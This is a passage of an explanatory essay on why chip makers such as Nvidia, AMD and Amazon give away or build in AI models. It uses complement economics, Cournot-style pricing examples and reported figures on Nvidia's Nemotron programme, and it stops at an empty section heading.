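# Free and Built-In AI Models: The Economics for Chip and Device Makers

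## Complementary products, AI models and the chips that run them

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is software that takes an input, such as a question or a photograph, and produces an output, such as an answer or a description. Customers need a chip to run the model, so the price of either product affects how much of the other they buy. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, gives some of its models away, and other hardware companies build models into the devices they sell. The price theory behind these decisions predates computers, and a small worked example can explain most of it.

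### Training, weights and inference

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units. The connections between units vary in strength, and these strengths, called weights, together hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers first feed the network billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to correct the network's mistakes. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which perform many calculations at the same time. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

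Training an AI model produces a file of numbers. The file for DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, contains 671 billion of them. Training is very expensive, but once it is done, the developer can give away copies of the file at almost no extra cost.

Running a finished model, which is called inference, uses chip time and electricity for every answer. Companies count and price the output in tokens, units of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they need more computing for each question. A free model still costs money to run, and much of that money goes to hardware suppliers.

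Developers release models in two main ways. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own hardware. The owner of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests to the owner's paid service. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the OECD considers that label imprecise because the developer may withhold the training data, code and documentation.

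Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that once DeepSeek had published R1's weights, any company could offer the model, so the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge for running it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for its closed o1-preview. The gap was still wide in July 2026, when GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, cost $4.40 per million output tokens and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 cost $50. GLM-5.2 had scored only about five points below the best closed model on a composite index of ability.

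### Who sells what

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry as a network of suppliers and customers. Chip companies are near the start of the chain. Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, TSMC manufactures chips, and ASML builds machines that print them. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud buy chips in bulk and rent out computing time. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral use that computing time to train models and run them for customers. Device makers such as Apple and Xiaomi sell phones and computers whose chips can run smaller models without a cloud company.

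Many firms do several of these jobs. Google rents out computing, develops closed models and releases open-weight ones. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements divide the chain into five layers, from computing power to applications. Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains* reports their finding that large American companies such as Nvidia and Apple work in all five. Unlike a company that sells only models, such a firm can accept a loss on one product if another gains more.

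The layers differ in how many sellers they have. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared them on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the sellers' squared market shares, on which a lone seller scores 10,000. American agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of leading models scores about 1,150, roughly what nine sellers of similar size would produce, and cloud computing scores 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, scores 4,174. The advanced packaging that joins memory to processor scores 8,100, and the machines for printing the most advanced chips score 10,000. These scores suggest that customers can change models more easily than they can do without a particular piece of hardware, which favours a hardware company that wants cheap models. However, a high score does not prove that a seller can charge what it likes.

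### Complements and Spolsky's principle

Economists call two products complements when a lower price or higher quality for one raises demand for the other. Cars and petrol are the usual example. *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (Gawer and Henderson, 2005) defines complements more formally as products that buyers value together at more than the sum of what they would pay for each alone. Models and AI chips are an extreme case, since model weights are useless without hardware to run them, and an AI chip is not much use without a model.

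The programmer Joel Spolsky turned this textbook economics into business advice in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his website Joel on Software: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." He argued that large companies were paying programmers to write free software because it was a complement of something else they sold. If flights to Miami become cheaper, more people fly there and hotels can fill more rooms, so a hotel owner should want air fares to be as low as possible. The lowest fare that airlines can sustain, which Spolsky called the "commodity price", arises when many of them offer indistinguishable flights. To commoditise a product is to push it towards that point, where sellers are interchangeable and the price is close to the cost of supply.

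Spolsky's best-known example is Microsoft, which licensed an operating system to IBM for IBM's personal computer but kept the right to license the same system to others. Hundreds of manufacturers copied IBM's machine, competition drove down the price of computers, and each computer sold needed an operating system. He also cited Transmeta, a processor maker that employed Linus Torvalds, the creator of the free operating system Linux. Spolsky's explanation was that a processor company wants operating systems to be cheap.

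*Laws of Tech*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, extends the rule to products with many layers. A company tries to control one layer that customers cannot avoid and encourages fierce competition in the others, so that the total price falls, sales grow and its own layer earns most of the profit. This is cheaper than buying the whole chain. Taboga applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that the owner of a bottleneck gains when everything next to it becomes a commodity.

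Spolsky thought it easy for software to commoditise hardware but "incredibly hard" for hardware to commoditise software, a warning that applies directly to chip makers. A hard drive from an IBM computer worked at once in a Dell, whereas people who had learned Microsoft Office would not leave it even for a free rival, because switching took time and trouble. AI models seem to lie between the two. Taboga lists several things that tie customers to a closed model, including stored conversations and connected software. Yet for some customers, switching may be more like swapping a hard drive than giving up Office. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

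### Three ways of joining a model to hardware

The simplest arrangement is the free download. A developer publishes the model's weights, and users buy their own hardware or rent it from a cloud company. Nvidia's Nemotron models, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss all reach users this way. The model and the hardware remain separate products, so a person who downloads an Nvidia model does not have to run it on an Nvidia chip. Taboga notes that an organisation also needs machine-learning staff and ways to test and monitor the model, so many customers pay someone else to run it.

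A device maker can instead install a model on a phone, laptop or other machine before selling it. The buyer pays one price and may never learn which model is inside. The weights are stored in the device's memory like any other software, so the maker can replace them with an update if the new model fits in memory and the chip is fast enough. Both this arrangement and the free download rely on a programmable chip, which can load and run any model that fits in its memory.

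The most permanent method is to build the model's weights into the chip's circuits. A customer with such a fixed-model chip has to buy a newer chip to get a newer model.

The differences matter because models become outdated. Taboga describes a model as fixed at a particular date, so on its own it cannot supply a price, a law or a news event that came after its training. Better models also arrive quickly. None of the leading models that Taboga compares for January 2025 appears in the equivalent comparison for July 2026. The owner of a programmable chip can replace an old model and keep the hardware, whereas a fixed-model chip becomes outdated along with its model.

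### A pricing example

Suppose that one company makes all the chips and another owns the only model. Customers need one of each, and the number of pairs they buy, Q, depends on the total price:

Q = 100 − (chip price + model price)

Suppose also that an extra chip or an extra copy of the model costs nothing to supply. Each company sets its own price to earn as much as it can, taking the other's price as given.

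If the chip maker raises its price by 1, it earns 1 more on each of the Q pairs it sells but loses one sale, which was worth the chip price. Raising the price therefore increases its earnings as long as Q is larger than the chip price, so its best price equals Q. The model's owner faces the same calculation, so both prices equal Q. That means 3Q = 100, and each company charges 33.3. Customers pay 66.7 for the pair and buy 33.3 pairs, and each company earns 33.3 × 33.3, or 1,111.

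If the model becomes free, Q is 100 minus the chip price alone. The chip maker still wants a price equal to Q, so it charges 50, sells 50 chips and earns 2,500.

| Arrangement | Price of the pair | Pairs sold | Chip maker's profit | Model owner's profit | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate monopolists | 66.7 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| Free model, one chip maker | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
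| One company sells both | 50 | 50 | – | – | 2,500 |

The chip maker has raised its price by half, but customers pay less in total than before. Its profit has risen by 1,389, of which 1,111 used to go to the model's owner and 278 is new profit from the lower total price. In this example, the chip maker would gain even from creating the free model itself, as long as that cost less than 1,389.

Two companies that were each trying to earn as much as possible had missed the new profit. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot explained why in 1838. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, he imagined one monopolist selling copper and another selling zinc to customers who wanted the metals only to make brass. He proved that brass always costs more under two separate owners than under one, even when the metals cost something to produce. Adding more separately owned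 ingredients raises the price further. If a third monopolist joined the chip-and-model example, each of the three would charge 25 and the total price would rise to 75.

This happens because each seller ignores the sales the other loses when it raises its price. If the two monopolists each charge 33.3 and the model's owner cuts its price by 1, they sell one more pair. The model's owner loses about 1 in profit, so it has no reason to make the cut, but the chip maker gains 33.3 without changing its own price. A single owner of both products would count that gain and keep cutting the price until the pair cost 50. A free model also brings the total price to 50, but all the profit goes to the chip maker.

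Salinger (2008), in *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*, shows the same trap with peanut butter and jelly, each sold by a monopolist. Each product costs $2 a jar to make and sells for $4, and each firm sells 2 million jars and earns $4 million. If the jelly maker alone cuts its price to $3.20, both firms sell 2.6 million jars, but the jelly maker's profit drops to $3.12 million. If both firms cut their prices to $3.60, each still sells 2.6 million jars and earns $4.16 million. Economists call the problem double marginalisation, because two sellers each add a profit margin to what the customer pays.

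The jump from 1,111 to 2,500 generously assumes that there is only one chip maker and that the free model is as good as the one it replaces. Nvidia has rivals whose chips can also run free models, and customers still pay for closed models that they consider better. The first question for a hardware company is therefore whether free models are still profitable when it may bear the cost of a model and competitors may take some of the sales. The second is whether it can earn recurring revenue, meaning repeated income from the same customer. A chip or a phone can outlast several generations of models, so the company might sell a new fixed-model chip for each generation or charge a subscription for updates. Whether that works depends on how quickly models go out of date and whether customers will pay again.

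## Why Nvidia and other chip makers give models away

In the pricing example, the chip maker was better off even if it had to pay for the free model itself. Nvidia now pays for free models on a large scale, and its executives openly say they expect to profit. "This is actually a business decision," said Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice-presidents leading work on Nemotron, Nvidia's main family of open-weight models. In a January 2026 interview, Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, he said that Nvidia's engineers learn from Nemotron what future chips will have to do, and that it helps other people build with AI, which gives Nvidia a larger market.

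Two of his colleagues have also argued the case in public. Jensen Huang campaigned for open models as chief executive until November 2026, when Nvidia announced his resignation. Kari Briski, who is responsible for generative AI software for businesses, has focused on what developers need from a supplier of models. Nvidia has continued the programme since Huang left, and announced new models on 1 December.

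### What Nvidia has released

Nvidia published its first Nemotron model in November 2023, and more than 500 technical staff now work on the project. The current generation, Nemotron 3, began in December 2025 with a small model called Nano. Nano has 31.6 billion parameters, or weights, but uses only about 3.2 billion for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, the network contains many specialised blocks and each token passes through a few of them. The whole model still has to fit in memory, but how much it calculates depends mainly on the active part.

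Nemotron 3 Super followed with 128 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. The largest version, Nemotron 3 Ultra, came out in June 2026 with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. Chinese financial journalist Bao Yilong reports in *英伟达开源战略升级* that Ultra came close to other leading open-weight models on some of Nvidia's own tests and produced answers much faster. An outside ranking still put it behind the best Chinese open-weight models and well behind the leading closed ones.

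In August 2026 Nvidia added Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a lighter model that can run on a single GPU, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026). At the same time, Nvidia released free routing software that sends easy tasks to a small, cheap model and saves a large one for the few tasks that need it.

On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super, the first model in a new family. It is due in early 2027, and Nvidia promised that it would generate tokens five times faster. In August, employees had told the news site The Information that the family's largest model would have at least a trillion parameters, although the main training run had not yet begun. The Korean journalist Park Ji-eun wrote at the time that a release was possible by late autumn, so the schedule may have slipped (박, 2026, *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발*).

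Other companies help Nvidia with this work. In March 2026 it formed the Nemotron Coalition, in which developers including Mistral, Cursor and Thinking Machines Lab help with training data, model design and testing. Another company, Prime Intellect, contributed 300,000 simulated environments in which Nemotron 4 can practise tasks. Nvidia also gives away models for robots, vehicles and biology, and it publishes much of its training data. Catanzaro thinks the data matters as much as the models, since a dataset or a technique can also lead somebody to start working on AI.

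### Buyers that closed services do not reach

Using a closed model means sending data to computers that another company controls, which some organisations cannot do. A military network may have no connection to the internet. A hospital may have to keep patient records inside the country, and a bank may need to inspect its model and be sure that nobody changes it without notice. Open weights let such organisations buy servers and run an existing model, when they would otherwise have to train their own or go without.

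Bao argues that model developers find this market scattered and hard to charge, whereas Nvidia can sell more hardware whenever an organisation sets up its own system. He gives two examples. The data-analysis company Palantir has brought Nemotron to isolated US government networks, where agencies can train the model on local machines and keep the resulting weights. Nvidia's paid business software supports the finished systems. In Japan, companies and research institutes use Nemotron's data to train Japanese-language models, with Nvidia servers for private computing and smaller Nvidia chips for devices.

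Nvidia's executives emphasize the variety in this market. Catanzaro compares AI to the internet, which retailers and hospitals adopted in different ways because its technology was open for them to adapt. Huang (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that open models let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training everything from scratch. Nvidia and Microsoft also led an open letter in July 2026 that called for a strong American supply of open models. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Nvidia has a commercial interest, since wider adoption of AI could increase sales of its chips.

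The complement argument also applies to customers' budgets. Bill Wong, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told The Daily Upside that software has traditionally accounted for much of the cost, so a business that gets its model free has "more money for hardware".

These reasons explain why Nvidia wants open-weight models to exist, but not why it should make its own when Meta, OpenAI and several Chinese companies have released theirs. Briski's answer, given at the launch of Nemotron 3, was that developers cannot depend on a supplier that releases one model and offers no plan for the next. She called OpenAI's gpt-oss "a fantastic model" but said OpenAI had previously gone more than five years without releasing an open-weight model. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Wants To Be Your Open Source Model Provider* quotes her as saying that if Nvidia has the best platform for developers, they will "choose our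 platform, choose our GPU".

Chinese models give Nvidia a second reason to make its own. They have dominated open-weight releases, and Gizmodo suggests that Nvidia wants new models to suit its chips better than those of China's growing chip industry. In its quarterly report for the three months to 26 April 2026, Nvidia similarly warns investors that demand for its products could fall if developers run open-source AI on competitors' hardware. Nemotron is partly meant to reduce that risk by giving developers a steady supply of free models already tuned for Nvidia's chips.

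Bao adds that an open-weight model far behind the closed ones will attract researchers and hobbyists, but a bank or a manufacturer will not buy a room full of servers for it. He says this is why Nvidia wants a model as large as Nemotron 4. By the same reasoning, a model of that size would change few purchasing decisions if it performed poorly on real work.

### Dependence on a few large customers

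Nvidia gets much of its revenue from a few buyers. In the quarter to 26 April 2026, three direct customers supplied 21% (about $17 billion), 17% and 16% of its $81.6 billion in sales. The annual figures in Nvidia's *Segment Information* show that this concentration is recent.

| Period | Largest direct customers, share of revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | 13% | 13% |
| Year to January 2025 | 12%, 11%, 11% | 34% |
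| Year to January 2026 | 22%, 14% | 36% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | 16%, 14% | 30% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 21%, 17%, 16% | 54% |

These percentages cover direct customers, the companies that buy from Nvidia itself. Many of them are manufacturers or distributors that build servers for others, so three direct customers may serve more than three final users. One final user may also buy through several direct customers. Bao notes that a single AI developer contributed what Nvidia called a meaningful amount of revenue indirectly, by renting computing from cloud companies.

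Closed models tend to concentrate Nvidia's sales among a few very large buyers, because a few developers train them and a few cloud companies run them. Any of these buyers can demand a discount or postpone an order, and losing even one would significantly reduce Nvidia's revenue. Free models make it possible to sell to many small buyers too. As Park explains, a business that could never afford to train its own model can adapt a free one, and then needs computing to train it further and run it. Small buyers have less bargaining power, and a thousand of them are unlikely to cancel in the same month.

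This argument comes more from outside commentators than from Nvidia's executives, who have little to gain by telling their largest customers that Nvidia would like to depend on them less. Huang said publicly that open and proprietary models would grow together. "Proprietary versus open is not a thing," he told an audience in March 2026, according to Briski's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*. Nvidia has a financial interest in both. In the April quarter it invested $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, including some AI developers that may use its chips through the cloud.

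Nvidia's customer base has begun to broaden. The company splits its data-centre revenue between "hyperscale" customers (the largest cloud and internet companies) and everyone else. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, hyperscale customers spent $60.1 billion and the others $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Spending by the others had risen 195% in a year. Combined with Nvidia's earlier figures, this means their share of data-centre revenue grew from about 31% to 44%.

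The shift is the one Nvidia's supporters would hope for, but it is little evidence about free models. The second group includes specialised AI cloud companies, which can be enormous and may rent their machines to closed developers. The boundary between the groups is also uncertain. Nvidia first reported hyperscale revenue of $37.9 billion for the April quarter, then raised the figure to $43.1 billion after reclassifying its revenue.

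### Customers that design their own chips

Several of Nvidia's largest buyers are also becoming its competitors. Amazon designs a chip called Trainium, and Bao cites the company's statement that nearly a million Trainium 2 chips were serving Anthropic's Claude. Google designs tensor processing units, or TPUs, for training and inference. Both companies still offer Nvidia's chips to their cloud customers, but Nvidia loses each job that moves to their own chips.

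Designing a chip makes sense for a company with a huge amount of similar computing work. If the design costs $500 million, it adds $500 to the cost of each chip when the company uses a million of them, but $50,000 when it uses 10,000. The work must also stay similar for long enough, because designing and making a chip takes time. A closed developer running one successful model for many millions of people comes close to the ideal case.

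Nvidia does better when AI workloads are varied and change quickly. Bao argues that the company is safest in a market where thousands of different models and applications grow at once. No single custom chip could suit all of them, and customers would value a GPU that can run whatever comes next. Free models encourage this variety because anyone can alter them for a particular job.

They also keep developers familiar with CUDA, the software programmers use to write code for Nvidia's GPUs. In 2006, Catanzaro was a graduate student at Berkeley, working on machine learning with another type of chip, when Nvidia's chief scientist visited and suggested he try CUDA. He rewrote one piece of his program in about fifteen minutes, and it ran roughly 200 times faster than his version for an ordinary processor. Nvidia's early support for academics later helped produce AlexNet, the image-recognition system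 that started the modern boom in neural networks. Catanzaro hopes Nemotron will help a graduate student somewhere do the same.

Lambert, who interviewed Catanzaro, concluded that Nvidia has a great advantage if most research happens on its GPUs. Catanzaro replied that Nvidia welcomes competition and is not trying to prevent it, but he also called the company "very self-interested" about staying close to researchers.

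Free models are an imperfect defence against custom chips, though, because Amazon and Google can download the same weights and adapt them to their own hardware. If a large share of customers settled on one open-weight model, running it would become the kind of stable, predictable work that suits a custom chip. The defence therefore depends more on a constant supply of new and different models than on the success of any one of them.

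### Learning what the next chip needs

Catanzaro puts this reason first. Nvidia builds hardware that does certain calculations extremely well, rather than trying to speed up every kind of computing, so it has to predict which calculations AI developers will want several years from now. A wrong guess wastes space on the chip. Since the Ampere generation, Nvidia's GPUs have had circuits for "sparse" networks, in which many weights are zero, and Catanzaro thinks developers still do not use those circuits enough.

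Nvidia runs its own training experiments because it can't learn enough by asking customers. Companies such as Meta try to help, he says, but the most useful facts about training come from very expensive experiments, and whoever pays for them keeps the results secret. Nvidia's engineers use their own experiments to learn how precisely a chip needs to store numbers, how the blocks in a mixture-of-experts model affect the network that connects the chips, and where data gets held up.

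Training a large model lets Nvidia test a new number format and show customers how to use it. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, with NVFP4, a format it designed for its Blackwell chips. NVFP4 uses about 4 bits for each number. The model's 550 billion weights would fill about 1,100 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but they need roughly 275 gigabytes at 4 bits, plus a small overhead. Nvidia says that a compressed version runs on four of its B200 chips.

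If experience with Nemotron improves the next generation of hardware, Nvidia can gain from every customer, including those who only run closed models, even if Nemotron's users buy no extra chips. Catanzaro even says the work lets Nvidia "continue to exist as a company". That claim is hard to check from outside, but it suggests how much he is prepared to spend on the work.

But by itself, this only justifies training models, since Nvidia could learn the same lessons and keep the weights private. The argument for releasing them is that Nvidia gives up very little. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so publishing them would give away what customers pay for. Nvidia's business depends on selling computer systems, as Catanzaro told Interconnects.

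Publishing a model also brings in free labour. Outside programmers adapt popular inference software to new open-weight models, and their improvements make Nvidia's hardware more attractive to customers. Bao cites Nvidia's figures that the cost per token of running DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model, on Blackwell chips fell to as little as a fifth of its earlier level within a month. The example shows that Nvidia can get some of this benefit from models that other companies paid to train.

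### Cheaper tokens and more use

It seems strange for Nvidia, which sells computing power, to give away routing software that is meant to help customers use less of it. The same is true of Nemotron 3.5 Decision, which Nvidia released on 1 December 2026 and which is meant to reduce the computing that AI agents need. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by searching, using other software and checking its own work.

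Nvidia is betting that use will grow faster than prices fall, which economists call elastic demand. If the price of a token halves and customers buy three times as many tokens, they spend 50% more. If they buy only one and a half times as many, they spend 25% less.

Bao supports the optimistic case with a forecast from the research company Gartner. Gartner expects that by 2030 running a trillion-parameter model will cost over 90% less than in 2025, while an agent will use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. If the cost per token falls by exactly 90%, a task that takes 5 times as many tokens will cost half as much as before, one that takes 10 times as many will cost the same, and one that takes 30 times as many will cost three times as much. The cost per task could therefore fall or rise, and total spending will also depend heavily on how many more tasks people give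 to agents once they are cheap.

Catanzaro argues more simply that whenever AI grows in any direction, Nvidia has an opportunity to grow with it, although he adds that this is "not automatic". Cheap tokens benefit a chip maker only if the extra work runs on its own chips, and only if the work expands at least as fast as better chips and software reduce the number of machines needed to do it.

### What the programme costs

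Nvidia does not report a separate total for Nemotron in its accounts. Press figures cover different things, and some may overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake.

Nvidia's recent deals are the clearest sign of its interest in open models. In August 2026, *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage* (Liang, 2026) reported that the company had spent $6 billion to license technology from the AI start-up Poolside and hire about 100 of its engineers. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. Huang said that 18 million people used the site and promised that it would remain open to every model and every make of chip. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the price at about 86 times the website's revenue, which implies revenue of about $150 million. Nvidia therefore either expects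 very fast growth or is counting on gains elsewhere in its business.

The Decoder reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years to build open-source models, citing a filing with American regulators. It said that executives had confirmed the plans to WIRED magazine. Another article, *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, gives the same amount but quotes the filings as saying that the money is for cloud computing to support "research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". DGX Cloud is Nvidia's own computing service, so part of the sum may have nothing to do with open models.

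Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* gives a third figure, the $27.0 billion that the company had promised to pay under multi-year agreements with cloud companies as of the end of January 2026. That was up from $26.0 billion three months earlier. Nvidia says these agreements support its research and development, which covers a lot more than Nemotron. The company does not say how much of the computing goes to models it gives away.

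The reported $26 billion for open models may be the earlier total for cloud agreements under another name, since the amounts match and both are attributed to a filing. However, the executives' confirmation suggests that Nvidia does have a large budget for models, whatever its exact size. The safest reading is that Nvidia has firmly committed $27.0 billion to general research computing, while the $26 billion for open models is a figure from a press report that Nvidia's published accounts do not clearly support.

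Park points out that the cloud agreements are odd because Nvidia rents back some of the GPUs it sells to cloud companies. Separately, in April 2026 Nvidia expected to begin leases worth $32.4 billion over the following years, mainly for data centres to support research and development. Again, it does not say how much of that is for Nemotron.

Even the largest of these sums is small compared with Nvidia's income. Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, or about $6 billion a week. The Poolside deal cost roughly one week of that income, and Hugging Face will cost about two.

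The same accounts allow a rough estimate of the extra sales the models would have to generate. If the $26 billion report is right and Nvidia spends the money evenly, the programme will cost $5.2 billion a year. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to produce the goods, so it would need around $7 billion of extra sales a year to break even. That is about 1.5% of its annual sales at the October quarter's rate. An effect this small could make the programme worthwhile and still be almost impossible to see in the accounts. Because the amount is so small relative to its sales, Nvidia can also afford to continue for years without knowing whether the models pay for themselves.

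### AMD and Amazon

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, has invested in models of its own by buying World Labs for $8.2 billion. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, develops "world models" that generate three-dimensional scenes for people or robots to explore. Nvidia already gives away models in this field under the name Cosmos.

Some of Nvidia's reasons apply to AMD at least as strongly. Generating moving 3D scenes takes a lot of computing, so AMD's engineers can learn from it what their next chips should do. AMD also needs to persuade developers to try ROCm, its alternative to CUDA, and good models that run on ROCm at release would help.

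The purchase is not yet an example of giving models away, though, because World Labs has charged for its main product, Marble, through monthly plans. If AMD keeps charging, it has bought a second business that happens to need chips, and it will want that business to make a profit. The deal would follow Nvidia's logic only if AMD published the weights or cut the price enough to attract many new users. AMD would then face a harder choice than Nvidia does, because it sells fewer AI chips and more of the people who downloaded a free model would probably run it on a competitor's hardware.

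Amazon's Ergo is a closer match. Amazon published the model's weights on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much to use, or about an eighth as much per completed task.

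Amazon wants to sell rented computing alongside Ergo. Many companies that choose a free model will still pay somebody to run it, and Amazon Web Services is an easy choice for those that already keep their data there. Amazon earns money whether they rent Nvidia's chips or Trainium, but with Trainium it does not have to pay Nvidia for the hardware. A free model can thus help Amazon reduce its dependence on Nvidia, and Nvidia may benefit similarly from Nemotron by relying less on Amazon.

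Amazon also earns money from running Claude, so it could lose revenue if a customer switches to a model that costs a tenth as much and spends less on computing as well. Ergo pays off for Amazon if it mostly attracts work that was too expensive before or would otherwise have gone to a Chinese model on another company's machines.

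## When a free model does not pay the chip maker

In the pricing example, a free model was worth 1,389 to the chip maker before it paid for the model. That figure assumes a single chip maker, a free model that matches the closed one, no other free models, and no other competitors to the closed developer. None of these assumptions holds in Nvidia's market. Dropping them one at a time shrinks the gain and in some cases turns it into a loss.

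### Sales that go to other chip makers

Anyone who downloads a free model can run it on any chip that supports it. The captured share, s, is the fraction of the extra hardware demand that goes to the company that released the model. That company gains 1,389 × s, so giving the model away is profitable only if this exceeds the model's cost.

If the model costs 500, releasing it is profitable only when s, the share the company captures, is above 36%. A company that captures 80% gains 1,111 and has 611 left after paying for the model, while one that captures 20% gains 278 and loses 222 overall. The smaller company would do better to wait for a larger rival to release a model and collect its 278 for free.

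The captured share can easily be lower than the company's share of the whole chip market. People who choose a free model to save money are likely to look for cheap chips too, and Bao notes that AMD is competing for this work with its MI350 chips and ROCm software. Some of the extra work may also go to idle machines. Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*, reported that rental prices for cloud GPUs in Asia had fallen, which may mean there is spare capacity there. Until customers use up that capacity, a popular free model leads to few new chip sales.

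Competitors also limit what the company giving away the model can charge for its chips. Suppose that competition holds the chip price at 20. A closed developer would then charge 40 for its model, customers would buy 40 pairs, and the chip makers would earn 800 in total. With a free model, customers would buy 80 pairs and the chip makers would earn 1,600. A company with a 60% share of the extra 800 would gain 480, compared with 833 under the simple formula. Nvidia is still some way from facing such tight limits on its prices, since it keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs.

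### A weaker free model

Let v be the most that any buyer would pay for a chip with the closed model, and v′ the most that any buyer would pay for a chip with the free one. In the original example both were 100. If the free model is worse, and every buyer's valuation falls by the same amount, demand becomes:

Q = v′ − chip price

The chip maker's best price is v′/2. At that price it sells v′/2 chips and earns v′²/4. It earned v²/9 with the closed model, so replacing that model with the free one pays only if v′/2 is greater than v/3, or v′ is more than two-thirds of v.

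| Top valuation with the free model | Chip price | Chips sold | Chip maker's profit | Change from closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | +1,389 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | +489 |
| 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 625 | −486 |

The threshold is lower if a worse model reduces every buyer's valuation by the same proportion, so that someone who would have paid only 10 for the pair loses very little. If every buyer values the pair with the free model at a fraction f of its value with the closed model, the chip maker still sells 50 chips, at a price of 50 × f, and earns 2,500 × f, which is more than 1,111 when f is above 4/9.

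These thresholds assume that all customers switch to the free model. Usually the closed model stays on sale, and customers who find the free one too weak keep paying for the closed one. A weak free model then does the chip maker little harm beyond its own cost, but it also brings in little revenue. The chip maker could still lose sales if the free model took so much revenue from closed developers that they trained less, because training also uses chips.

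Spolsky noticed this difficulty in 2002, when he asked in an essay on Joel on Software why the makers of video chips did not commoditise games. He answered that a hit such as *Halo* has no real substitutes, just as somebody who goes out to see the new *Star Wars* film will not settle for a Woody Allen film. Some AI customers seem to feel the same way about models. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 cost about eleven times as much per output token as GLM-5.2, which scored only about five points lower, and people still bought it. Some of them may have found it troublesome to switch, but the price of the second-best model also hardly matters to customers with a job that only the best one can do.

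### A free model that already exists

If an equally good free model is already available, releasing another adds nothing to demand for chips. The chip maker pays for the model but earns only what it would have earned anyway. The spending lacks what economists call additionality, which means producing a benefit that would not have happened otherwise.

Suppose the best existing free model is worth 85% of a closed one to every buyer, and everyone uses it. The chip maker's profit is 2,500 × 0.85, or 2,125. If it releases a model worth 90%, its profit rises to 2,250, a gain of 125. If its model is worth 80%, it gains nothing.

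Nvidia seems to have been in the second position in the summer of 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was far ahead of Nemotron 3 Ultra on benchmarks, according to Zhang's *SemiAnalysis：Kimi K3碾压英伟达最强开源模型，美国委员会模式失灵*. SemiAnalysis blamed the Nemotron Coalition, which it thought encouraged groupthink, and suggested that Nvidia set up three competing teams. That might produce a better model, but Nvidia would be spending more on something its customers can already get from China.

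According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026), the Poolside deal was meant to produce a model that could compete with DeepSeek and Kimi K3, and Nvidia would invest a further $1 billion in Poolside. Any good free model can help sell Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia has reason to welcome Kimi K3. But that does not explain why it should pay billions of dollars to match it.

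The best reason for Nvidia to make its own model is that Chinese models may not remain available to all its customers. Some American agencies and companies already won't use them. Nvidia also warns in its annual report that the US government is considering restrictions on the company's ability to support third-party applications and models. Constellation Research's *Nvidia Nemotron* cites this warning in calling Nemotron a form of insurance. Suppose there were a one-in-five chance that customers would lose every good free model except Nvidia's, and that Nvidia would capture all the extra demand. Having its own model would then be worth a fifth of 1,389, or 278, on average, which is enough to justify a cheap model but not an expensive one.

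Releasing free models is also less valuable to Nvidia as insurance when other companies release them too. OpenAI, Google and Amazon have all released open-weight models in the United States, so Nvidia would be the last supplier left only if those companies stopped making such models or their models were too weak.

### Developers who already compete

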